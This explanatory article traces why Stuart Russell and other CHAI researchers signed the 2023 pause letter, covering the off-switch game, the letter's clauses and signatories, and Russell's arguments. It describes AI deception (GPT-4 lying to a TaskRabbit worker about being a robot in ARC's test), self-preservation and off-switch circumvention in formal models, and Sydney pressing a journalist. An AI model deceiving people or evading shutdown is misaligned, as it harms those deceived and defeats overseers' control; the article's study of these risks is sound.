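# Why human-compatible AI researchers signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments

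## Who the human-compatible AI researchers are and what they argued before 2023

Human-compatible AI is an approach in which designers build a machine to serve people's preferences but leave it unsure what those preferences are. Its best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. In March 2023 he and several colleagues signed "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter". In it the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict the next word of text and then adjusted to behave as an assistant.

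The signatures mark a change from the end of 2015, when Russell and the institute's president wrote that people working on beneficial AI did not want to slow research down. Most of the technical argument behind Russell's signature dates from between then and the letter, as do several public statements on regulation, some pointing towards a pause and others away from it. Russell did most of the group's public speaking, so its recorded views are largely his.

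### The center and its people

Russell was an established AI researcher before he took up the subject. He wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, and more than 1,500 colleges and universities use it, according to Time's profile *Stuart Russell*. Around 2013 he began to ask what would happen if AI researchers achieved their goals. He also joined the campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack people without human supervision, after Human Rights Watch emailed him that year.

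CHAI opened in 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a program on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) names the people who joined Russell at the start: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Because the group extended beyond Berkeley from the start, affiliation with CHAI is poor evidence of any one member's views on policy. The planned research was technical and included inferring what people value from text and video, handling objectives that contain loosely defined words such as "health", and allowing for people's inconsistency.

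Open Philanthropy's staff said they backed Russell in particular because they knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI. They also listed his existing funding, which included about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, the publisher of the pause letter. His connection with the institute was therefore at least seven years old when he signed.

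In 2019 Russell presented the argument to general readers in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. According to Time, the book opens with a joke in which an alien civilization emails to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receives an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society for AI, later gave him a $25,000 prize for his work on the foundations of "provably beneficial AI" (AAAI, *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner*, 2025).

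### Fixed objectives, and the alternative

Most AI research follows what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model. People write down an objective, such as a cost to minimize or a reward to accumulate, and the machine searches for the actions that best achieve it. The machine is considered intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve that objective. This approach works very well for chess and Go, because the rules define winning exactly. Outside such games, Russell argues, people can almost never state what they want completely and correctly, and a machine that pursues an incomplete objective will sacrifice whatever its designers left out.

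Russell's present-day example is the software that selects what people see on social media. Its designers typically set it to maximise clicks. It can get more clicks by showing people what they like, or by feeding them material that changes them so that their clicking becomes more predictable. Nobody at the company has to intend this, and Russell says only that the effect may contribute to polarization.

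The same mistake does more harm when the machine is more capable. A system that pursues a fixed objective has reason to acquire resources and prevent interference, because interference would keep it from achieving the objective. Russell sums this up by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The argument requires only a competent machine, not a conscious or malicious one, and people who are bad at specifying what they want. Russell illustrates the last point with genie stories, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two.

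The psychologist Steven Pinker finds Russell's scenario incoherent. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), an essay on Russell's BBC Reith Lectures that year, reports Pinker's objection that the scenario assumes both engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control untested, and a machine that is brilliant but misunderstands its instructions. The second part of the objection seems mistaken, because the machine in Russell's scenario may understand perfectly well what people would have preferred, but its objective gives that preference no weight. The first part is harder to dismiss. It assumes that companies and governments will test systems before deploying them, which is an empirical question.

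Russell's alternative has three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Under this preference uncertainty, the program assigns a probability to each of many possible sets of preferences and revises those probabilities as it observes what people say and do. Russell notes that AI researchers had accepted since the 1980s that a machine cannot be sure of the state of the world, but they went on assuming that it could be sure of its goal.

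The mathematical justification for assuming that a machine knows its objective holds only if the machine can never learn more about that objective. In that case, it can replace the possible objectives with their average and behave just like a machine with one known objective. The justification fails if the machine can receive more evidence, such as seeing a person reach for the off switch.

### The off-switch game

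Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) turned this into a small formal model in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for her, but it has only a probability distribution over that number.

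Suppose the robot assigns a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. The human knows which it is.

| The robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 (probability 0.6) | If the action is worth −10 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

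Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, entirely because in the bad case the human presses the switch and a loss of 10 becomes 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, when the human is rational, the robot's gain from waiting is the smaller of two quantities. The first is the probability that the action is good times its average benefit if good, and the second is the probability that it is bad times its average harm if bad. Here the quantities are 6 and 4, so the gain is 4. The gain is above zero as long as the robot gives any weight to both possibilities.

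If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, acting and waiting both give 10, so it gains nothing by deferring. If there is even a slight chance that the human will press the switch by mistake, waiting is worse than acting. A certain robot with a fallible overseer therefore has a reason to get around the off switch, and the standard model describes such a robot.

The gain also shrinks long before certainty, falling to 0.1 at 99 percent confidence in the +10. If stopping to ask lost more than 0.1 points, it would wipe out the gain, but the model includes no such loss.

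It also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth to her and chooses accordingly. If she instead got it wrong some fraction of the time, whatever the stakes, waiting in the example above would be worth 6 minus ten times that fraction, and it would stop beating immediate action once she erred in 40 percent of cases. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people err mostly when little is at stake, but a robot will still override a sufficiently unreliable human. They accept this result, giving the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

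The result has two further limits. First, it assumes that the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. The authors concede that a robot with another source might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Second, a robot that is much less sure than its evidence warrants keeps waiting when it should act, and the loss grows with the number of options it has.

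In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a separate group of researchers called the bell-curve beliefs and the model of human error in *The Off-Switch Game* typically unrealistic, and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error. The original paper also left open what happens when the human is unsure of the robot's plans, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) returned to the problem of limited information.

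The game shows that a machine's design can make it willing to be switched off, under conditions that can be written down. It does not show how to build a capable system of that kind. In 2022 Russell still described most of that work as yet to be done. He said researchers would have to remove the assumption of a known objective from search, planning, reinforcement learning and other areas of AI, and then rebuild each one. He also had not settled whose preferences should count when a machine's actions affect many people, or what should happen when preferences change.

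### Why a language model offers no such argument

GPT-4 came from a different process, which has two stages. In the first, developers run a huge quantity of text through a neural network. At each point the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. After very many repetitions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. In the second stage, people write sample answers and judge which of the network's answers are better. Developers train a second network to predict those judgments, then adjust the first so that its answers score higher. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

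Neither training stage includes the conditions that the off-switch proof relies on. The first trains the network to predict text accurately, and the second trains it to score well on a measure it is given. Neither requires the network to hold probabilities over what its user wants, or to treat an interruption as evidence that it has misjudged the user's wishes. The finished assistant may well ask clarifying questions and stop when told to, because the people judging its answers liked that. But this deference is a habit from training, and nobody has proved when it will hold.

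Human feedback looks a lot like Russell's third principle, since the judges' choices are human behaviour and carry information about preferences. For Russell, though, the main difference between the two models is whether information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is running. The judges' choices arrive during training. What a user types reaches the network later and often changes what it does, but there is no guarantee about how the network will use that information.

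The argument about the other kind of machine does not apply to language models, but that does not mean a language model would resist being switched off. How much the difference matters depends on whether developers must show that a system is safe or others must show that it is dangerous.

### What the group had said in public

In its first large public statement, the group called for research. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the appeal in January 2015, and the text is still on the Future of Life Institute's website as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories recommended more work on making AI systems robust and beneficial because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The reprint in AI Magazine that winter, also titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015),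 lists the early names in the order of signing, with Russell first and Selman fourth, followed soon after by three founders of the AI company DeepMind and by Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop or delay anything, so people who ran laboratories could sign easily.

It still drew criticism. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives an annual Luddite Award for what it considers the year's worst anti-technology ideas, and in December 2015 it nominated "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". The next month, ITIF (2016) announced that they had won with 27 percent of a public vote among ten nominees. The announcement names Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking but not Russell, though he plainly felt included. He also belonged to another nominated group, the advocates of a ban on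 "killer robots".

His reply, written with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, came out on Christmas Eve, before the result. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) wrote that the goal of the beneficial-AI movement was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". No other statement in the record suggests as clearly that a pause was not the aim. They mentioned a slowdown only as a danger, warning that a visible failure of control, similar to the stock market's "Flash Crash", might destroy public confidence and hold the field back.

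Yet the same reply contains the reasoning that leads most naturally to a pause. Russell and Tegmark argued that the hardest questions about controlling AI might take decades to answer, so researchers should start at once to have the answers in time. This argument supports more research now if powerful AI is a long way off, but if it is close, more research may not be enough and somebody has to ask for more time. In 2015 they could stop at recommending research, because the surveys they cited gave estimates of when powerful AI would arrive that ranged from never to not very far off.

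Russell did support a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In the same article, he and Tegmark defended it by comparing it with the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which they said had not kept biology and chemistry from flourishing. The ban would apply to one use of AI and leave research on the general technology free to continue.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) come closer to the language of the pause letter. The 23 principles grew out of a conference that the institute organised in California. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides that the institute hosts, Russell (2017) started from the premise that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than people. The fifth Asilomar principle has teams cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. The twentieth holds that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth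 and that people should manage it with "commensurate care and resources", and the twenty-second demands strict control of systems designed to improve or copy themselves. The list includes no call for a halt and no consequences for developers who ignore the principles. It did give critics a standard for faulting the laboratories, and the institute quoted the twentieth principle in the pause letter six years later.

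The group came closest to proposing a way of holding back particular systems in August 2019. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019) summarises a piece that Nitzberg, the center's executive director, wrote with Olaf Groth and Russell. They wanted a body like the FDA, the US agency that decides whether a medicine may go on sale, for algorithms that can alter people's preferences. Companies would have to run digital clinical trials before using such an algorithm on billions of people. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, at least for one class of software. But the proposal would delay release, while the pause letter was aimed at training, which happens earlier and out of public view.

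*If We Succeed*, published in the spring of 2022, was Russell's last long statement before GPT-4. In it he wrote that the standard model, on which developers build almost all current systems, makes the loss of control that Turing foresaw "almost inevitable". He did not call for a halt. He wrote that the momentum behind AI "appears unstoppable" because raising everyone on Earth to a comfortable living standard would, by his estimate, be worth $13.5 quadrillion in today's money. He wanted researchers to agree first on how to design provably beneficial systems, so that policy-makers would know what to regulate. He was gloomy about enforcement, given the world's record with malicious software. He mentioned outright bans on thinking machines only as they appear in two novels, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, and he hoped for something "less drastic".

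Russell also thought there was time before general-purpose AI arrived. He wrote that language systems' understanding was "brittle and often parrot-like", and he expected the field to move back over the coming decade from pure deep learning towards logic and probability. He thought general-purpose AI would take more than additional data and computing power. It needed conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody could predict when those would come. In 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of the field, had guessed that they would take between five and 500 years, and Russell said in 2022 that this was still true.

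## March 2023: what the letter asked for and who signed it

OpenAI released GPT-4, which the pause letter would treat as an upper limit, on 14 March 2023, about a year after Russell called language systems' understanding brittle. OpenAI's launch of its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November had already set off intense competition to build more capable LLMs, which Russell (2023) called a "competitive sprint" in *Progress Report*, his center's account of its year.

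On 22 March researchers at Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about early experiments with GPT-4. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, so the title made a large claim about GPT-4, which had been released eight days earlier.

The Future of Life Institute dated the pause letter 22 March, the same date as the Microsoft paper. The letter cited that paper as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, along with an ABC News report of 16 March on the worries of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Unless the institute's staff had seen the paper in advance, they were still editing the letter on 22 March, little more than a week after GPT-4's release.

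The public saw the letter about a week later. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, the staff wrote that someone had broken the embargo and shared the letter on social media. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, described the list of names as it stood on Tuesday 28 March, and Time published his story one minute after midnight, New York time, on the 29th. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* (2023), Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and the founder of Mila, a Quebec AI institute, signed on 29 March. Accounts correctly date the letter to either 22 March, the date on the document, or 29 March, the date of its release.

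Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter and consulted AI experts "such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and the heads of several non-profits that work on AI. The other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. Russell's signature is therefore more informative than most, because he had a chance to influence the wording, though the institute has not said which words, if any, were his. Russell already sat on the institute's scientific advisory board when CHAI opened, as Conn (2016) mentioned in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

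### The letter, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens with the claim that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". A footnote lists twelve works in support, including Russell's *Human Compatible*; *The Alignment Problem* by Brian Christian, a CHAI affiliate; and a paper co-written by Lawrence Chan, a graduate student at the center. Four of the experts on the list soon objected, Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

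The letter cites *Human Compatible* but contains none of the book's argument about fixed objectives, uncertain preferences and off switches, so a person could sign it without accepting Russell's diagnosis or even having heard of it.

The drafters next quoted the Asilomar principle that advanced AI should be planned for with commensurate care, and wrote that nobody was doing this. They wrote that laboratories were locked in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that no one, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. This passage is the closest to what people at CHAI were saying about LLMs. In the center's report for that year, Russell and his staff wrote that nobody designs such models in the traditional sense, and that a trained network works on unknown principles. Their example was a simple strategy, found by researchers at the center, that beat superhuman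 Go programs although no human player would have fallen for it.

The letter then asks four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart and replace them? Should they risk losing control of their civilization? The systems of 2023 could already do in part what the first two questions describe. The last two, which had been Russell's subject for a decade, concern systems that did not yet exist. The letter gives all four the same answer, that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Someone who thought human extinction very unlikely could still agree with that, because it is a claim about who should decide.

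The letter then gives a general rule that people should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This confidence must be well justified and must increase with the size of a system's potential effects. Like the 2019 proposal for an FDA for algorithms, the rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it applies to any powerful system. The letter does not specify who "we" are, what evidence would justify confidence, or who would judge it.

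The letter quoted a recent OpenAI statement on AGI, which said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grows. The letter added: "We agree. That point is now." The quotation was well chosen, but OpenAI had not endorsed a pause. A laboratory that limits the growth of its computing power can still train larger models, only more slowly, and an independent reviewer may well approve a training run.

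The pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 was to start immediately, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

Kahn (2023) pointed out in the Fortune article *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter did not define a model's power or explain how anyone would verify a pause. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute suggested that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold. It also explained that the request applied only to the "very small pool" of developers able to train such models.

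The suggestion helps, but GPT-4 was an awkward threshold. OpenAI's technical report on the model left out the usual details, as Akhil (2023) complained that same week in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, so an outside inspector would have had no official figure to compare a new training run with.

The length of the pause was also open to interpretation. The drafters asked for at least six months and named no condition for ending the pause. Taken alone, that is a request for a half-year break, after which training resumes. But their general rule was that a lab should not build a more powerful system until there are good grounds for confidence in it, and that could take years. The institute acknowledged in its FAQ that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". People who wanted a short break and people who wanted a halt until the safety problem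 was solved could both sign, so a signature alone does not show which of the two someone wanted.

The letter called on AI labs and independent experts to use the pause to jointly write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. It also called on developers to work with policy-makers on regulation, including new authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

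The letter asked a handful of laboratories to stop one kind of work and left most of the field alone. The drafters wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general, "merely a stepping back" from the race towards ever-larger and unpredictable models. They wanted researchers to go on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret, and they looked forward to a "long AI summer" in which people would enjoy what already existed. The FAQ adds that companies could keep products already on the market in use. In 2015, Russell and Tegmark had said that they did not want to slow AI research down. The letter moved some way from that position but did not reverse it entirely.

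The drafters also claimed that society had paused dangerous technologies before. Their footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline (the genes people pass on to their children), gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new abilities such as spreading more easily, and eugenics. These are poor parallels for a six-month pause, since few people who oppose cloning or eugenics expect them to resume after a safety review. The institute offered a better parallel in its FAQ. In the 1970s biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and at a 1975 conference at Asilomar they prohibited some experiments and set rules for the rest. Research then continued under those rules, which is roughly what the drafters said they wanted for AI.

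### How many people signed

The earliest lists of signatories are unreliable. Altman's name appeared and then disappeared, and Perrigo reported that Time could not verify that all the signatures were genuine. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that some people had added names "incorrectly and maliciously" before it was ready to publish. It said it had since improved its checks, and it vouched for the signatories at the top of the list but not for those further down.

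The totals are confusing too. Perrigo counted more than 1,000 names, and Kahn counted more than 1,100 a few hours later. On Friday 31 March, Reuters reported more than 1,800. That day the institute claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors in its FAQ, and Akhil put the total at over 30,000 in its newsletter. These figures cannot all count the same thing. Perhaps Reuters counted the names on display and the newsletter counted everyone who had filled in the form, but the institute did not explain the gap.

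Five weeks later the count had fallen to 27,565, according to the Future of Life Institute's PDF of 5 May 2023, possibly because staff had been removing false or duplicate entries. Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter*, on the first anniversary, that more than 30,000 people had signed. In August 2026 the letter's page showed 31,810 signatures. The form was still open then, so that total may include people who signed long after the proposed six-month pause would have ended.

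Some papers report more than 50,000 signatures, far above any of the institute's own totals. The higher figure may include unchecked entries, but this is a guess. The safest number for the spring of 2023 is 27,565.

The names at the top of the letter mattered more to its reception than the number of signatures. The May PDF lists Bengio first, Russell second and Bart Selman third, ahead of Elon Musk, though Musk got the headlines. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the writer Yuval Noah Harari appear soon after. Perrigo found at least four Google employees on the early list, three of them from DeepMind, and nobody from OpenAI.

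### The signatories from Russell's circle

At least ten people with some role at CHAI appear on the list. The six most closely connected with the center or with its public work are these:

| Signatory | How the letter lists them | Role at CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science at Berkeley, director of the Center for Intelligent Systems | Founder and faculty director |
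| Bart Selman | Professor of computer science at Cornell, past president of AAAI | Founding investigator and faculty member |
| Michael Wellman | Professor and chair of computer science and engineering, University of Michigan | Founding investigator and faculty member |
| Mark Nitzberg | Executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI | Executive director |
| Andrew Critch | President of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, chief executive of Encultured AI, research scientist at Berkeley | Research scientist |
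| Gillian Hadfield | Professor and director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, University of Toronto | Affiliate |

The center's May 2023 report lists the roles of Russell and Hadfield. Hadfield is a legal scholar, not the Hadfield-Menell who worked on the off-switch game. The previous year's *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) lists Critch as a research scientist. Selman and Wellman were founding investigators in 2016, and CHAI's *Our People* still listed both as faculty in September 2026, so they almost certainly held the position in 2023.

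The evidence that Wellman signed is weaker than the evidence for the other five. The May PDF includes only a sample of prominent signatories, and he is not among them. His name comes from a copy of the list that the blog Career Settler posted in March, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). The entry gives his university and title correctly, but false names were getting onto the list at that time.

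The same copy includes three more affiliates of the center: Jakob Foerster of Oxford, Tom Lenaerts of the Université Libre de Bruxelles and David Krueger of Cambridge. Both the blog's copy and the PDF include Vincent Corruble of the Sorbonne, who became an affiliate at about the same time as Foerster and Lenaerts, and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. Conitzer wrote a paper with Russell and Critch in 2022, but the center's reports do not clearly identify him as an affiliate, so he is better described as a collaborator.

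The ten known signatories were a minority of the center, which in April 2022 had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of five. More of them may have signed, since a list of prominent names would be unlikely to include students and junior researchers. The signatories did not commit the center itself. Of the six in the table, only Nitzberg signed under its name, and Russell's entry gives a different Berkeley center.

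Five of the eight founding members, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan, Tom Griffiths, Joseph Halpern and Satinder Singh Baveja, do not appear in the May PDF's sample or among the first 237 names in the blog's copy. They may be further down the list, which has tens of thousands of names. If they did not sign, their reasons are unknown. The institute did not publish the names of the people it approached, and a researcher who received the letter might have left it unsigned because they disagreed with the whole idea, disliked one sentence, or did not get round to answering the email.

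## Stuart Russell's reasons for signing, April to August 2023

Most signatories only signed their names, but Stuart Russell explained his decision repeatedly, starting with a Guardian article on 2 April, four days after the letter came out. He hoped the letter would at least lead to a "serious and focused conversation" among policy-makers, technology companies and researchers about safeguards. This hope was modest compared with the letter's request that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023), a short notice of the article by his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a firmer summary of the article's conclusion, that governments must step in if big technology firms refuse to see the risks.

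On 5 April Russell gave a public talk in Berkeley, the first of four lectures advertised in CITRIS's *Stuart Russell on Ethical AI Decision-making*. The same week, he defended his signature on American radio, in Science Friday's *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities*. He also spoke to the Indian magazine Business Today in April and to CNN at the end of May. The World Economic Forum recorded a podcast with him within weeks of the letter but released it in August.

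Russell told CNN that he "wasn't involved in writing" the letter, though the Future of Life Institute named him among the experts its staff consulted. Both statements can be true if he only commented on a draft. Still, his remark is a reason not to treat the letter's wording as his, and he often described its purpose in different terms.

Russell argued that nobody knows how GPT-4 works or whether it has goals of its own, and that training a machine to imitate people, who have goals, may give it goals too. He argued that GPT-4 plans poorly but its successors may plan well, and that nobody knows how to keep power over systems more capable than people. He also argued that companies will not stop unless governments make them.

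### Nobody knows how GPT-4 works

Developers know how they train a large language model, but not how the trained model arrives at an answer. Russell often described such a model as having about a trillion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and being trained on 20 or 30 trillion words of text. For CNN, he compared it to a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, whose trainers adjust every link and then "hope for the best".

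The trillion parameters and trillions of words that Russell gave for GPT-4 were outside estimates. OpenAI had withheld the model's size, training compute and dataset construction in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. Russell marked the word count as an estimate in Business Today's *We do not understand how these systems work*, saying "we think", but he qualified the parameter count only with "about" or "perhaps".

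He also called the parameter changes random, which is misleading because the training algorithm calculates them. The randomness comes mainly from the starting values and the order of the training text.

Neither error weakens the argument. A network with a tenth as many parameters would be about as hard to interpret. Russell told CNN that publishing the parameters would not help, because the developers cannot interpret them either.

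Russell's favourite example was that GPT-4 could write a mathematical proof as a Shakespeare sonnet. In an interview reported by D'Cruze (2023) in *We haven't the faintest idea*, he said the training text was unlikely to contain anything close to that. His answer to how the system does it was "we haven't the faintest idea", and he gave the same answer to his own question of whether such systems have goals.

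Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of the Microsoft paper on GPT-4's "sparks" of general intelligence, whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals and was pursuing them. Bubeck and his colleagues had spent weeks testing what the model could and could not do. He replied, "We have no idea," according to Russell's account in the Guardian.

Bubeck's group had studied GPT-4 by giving it tasks and examining its answers, a method unlikely to settle whether it had goals. His reply is therefore good evidence that a well-informed researcher did not know, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 had goals. Russell used the reply only to show this ignorance. He thought it irresponsible to deploy a system around the world without knowing whether it was pursuing goals of its own.

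OpenAI knew some things about GPT-4 in advance, so the claim that "no one understands these systems" is incomplete. Its engineers trained small models with up to 10,000 times less computation, fitted a curve to the models' errors in predicting text, and used it to forecast GPT-4's error accurately. From models with at most 1,000 times less computation, they also forecast how many problems GPT-4 would solve in part of a programming test.

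But a forecast of a model's total score does not show how the model gets its answers. OpenAI also conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, earlier models had done worse on one task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### How well feedback corrects a model

Russell described correcting a model with human feedback as saying "good dog" and "bad dog". To show the result, he quoted OpenAI's claim in the Guardian that GPT-4 followed company policy 29 percent more often when responding to sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice and self-harm. He quoted the figure correctly but left out OpenAI's statement, in the same sentence, that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for content the company forbids.

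On Science Friday, a few days later, he said that GPT-4 was "29% better" at avoiding a list of forbidden things, including telling people how to make chemical weapons. Requests for chemical weapons instructions presumably count as forbidden content, where the improvement was 82 percent. He later told the World Economic Forum that GPT-4 "misbehaves 29% less often", which is a different quantity.

If the earlier model followed the policy on 70 of every 100 sensitive requests, a 29 percent rise takes it to about 90 and cuts its failures from 30 to about 10, a drop of two-thirds. If it started at 30, the same rise takes it to about 39 and cuts its failures by only an eighth. In general, if the earlier model complied with a fraction *c* of requests, a 29 percent rise in compliance cuts failures by 0.29*c*/(1 − *c*), which equals 29 percent only when *c* is one half.

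Russell's looser versions mostly made OpenAI's progress look smaller than the company had claimed. They also made it easier for him to say on the radio that the company had "no control" over the model, which is too strong, since an 82 percent reduction is a fair amount of control. OpenAI did lack a guarantee, and that was enough for Russell's argument. The company wrote in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, that its safety measures were "limited and remain brittle in some cases".

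### Whether imitation gives a machine goals

Russell thought it a "reasonable assumption" that language models acquire goals in training, and that once something activates a goal, the model chooses words that advance it as well as words that sound plausible. He reasoned that the people who wrote the training text had goals, and that a machine with similar goals would be good at producing similar words. His examples for the World Economic Forum were a politician who makes speeches to win office, an academic who writes to convince readers that he is right, and somebody in a chat room who is trying to get a date.

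His example was the conversation between Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, and Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sydney kept urging Roose to leave his wife, even after he tried to change the subject to baseball and to buying a rake. Russell thought the natural explanation was that Sydney had a goal, though he allowed that there could be others. One is that the network was continuing a familiar kind of story about a lovesick machine. As Russell recalled later in the interview, Roose had asked Sydney to give free rein to its dark side, and that request invites such a story.

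This is the most speculative of the five steps. A network probably has to represent what a politician wants to predict what the politician will say next, but this does not imply that the network wants the same thing, or anything, once the conversation moves on. Russell's confidence also varied. In April he said that it "would make sense" for training to create goals, then said he did not know whether it had. In May he told CNN that an entity with goals like ours was the "natural place you're going to end up".

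In the Berkeley talk, Russell also asked what would follow if he was right. New Savanna's *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), a blog post with transcribed passages, reports that he distinguished two kinds of goal. A common goal, such as limiting climate change, satisfies everyone no matter who achieves it. An indexical goal is tied to the person who has it. If Russell wants coffee, a helpful robot should learn to bring him a cup, and a robot that learned by imitation to want coffee for itself would be no use to him.

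Russell was responding to the hope that a system trained to imitate people might, almost by accident, come to want what is good for them. He replied that "Imitation learning is not alignment." People have many indexical goals, meaning goals for themselves, so a machine that copied those goals well could end up competing with people. This may be harmless for some goals, but it is serious when the goal is to rule the universe.

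### The CAPTCHA test

Russell's most vivid evidence about GPT-4's behaviour came from a test before the model's release. GPT-4 was getting a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to help it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and it replied that it was not and that it had a vision impairment. Russell cited this in the Guardian to show that GPT-4 could deliberately lie to a human being.

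Russell told the story more fully to the World Economic Forum. In that version, somebody asked GPT-4 how it would get into a system protected by a CAPTCHA, it "figured out" that it could pay a person to solve the puzzle, and it later admitted the deception when asked. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that ran the test, afterwards published a step-by-step record, and several parts of Russell's version do not match it.

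According to the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, the researchers told GPT-4 at the start that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name ("Mary Brown") and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no web browser, so it wrote commands, and a researcher carried them out and typed back what appeared on the screen.

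The worker opened the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed in its written reasoning to hand the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that line with a hint that the TaskRabbit worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker only after this change, and its request for help led to the question about robots.

GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. The published record contains no instruction to deceive the worker, though the researchers withheld the exact wording of their prompts. The software had GPT-4 write out its reasoning before acting, and GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Russell seems to have turned this passage into a confession made after the lie, but GPT-4 wrote it beforehand, and nobody had questioned the model about the lie.

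The trick also failed, because the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time GPT-4 submitted the worker's answer, and the researcher ended the run. The short version in the system card, as Boing Boing (2023) reprinted it two days after GPT-4's release, stops when the worker sends the solution, so its readers could not have known that the trick failed.

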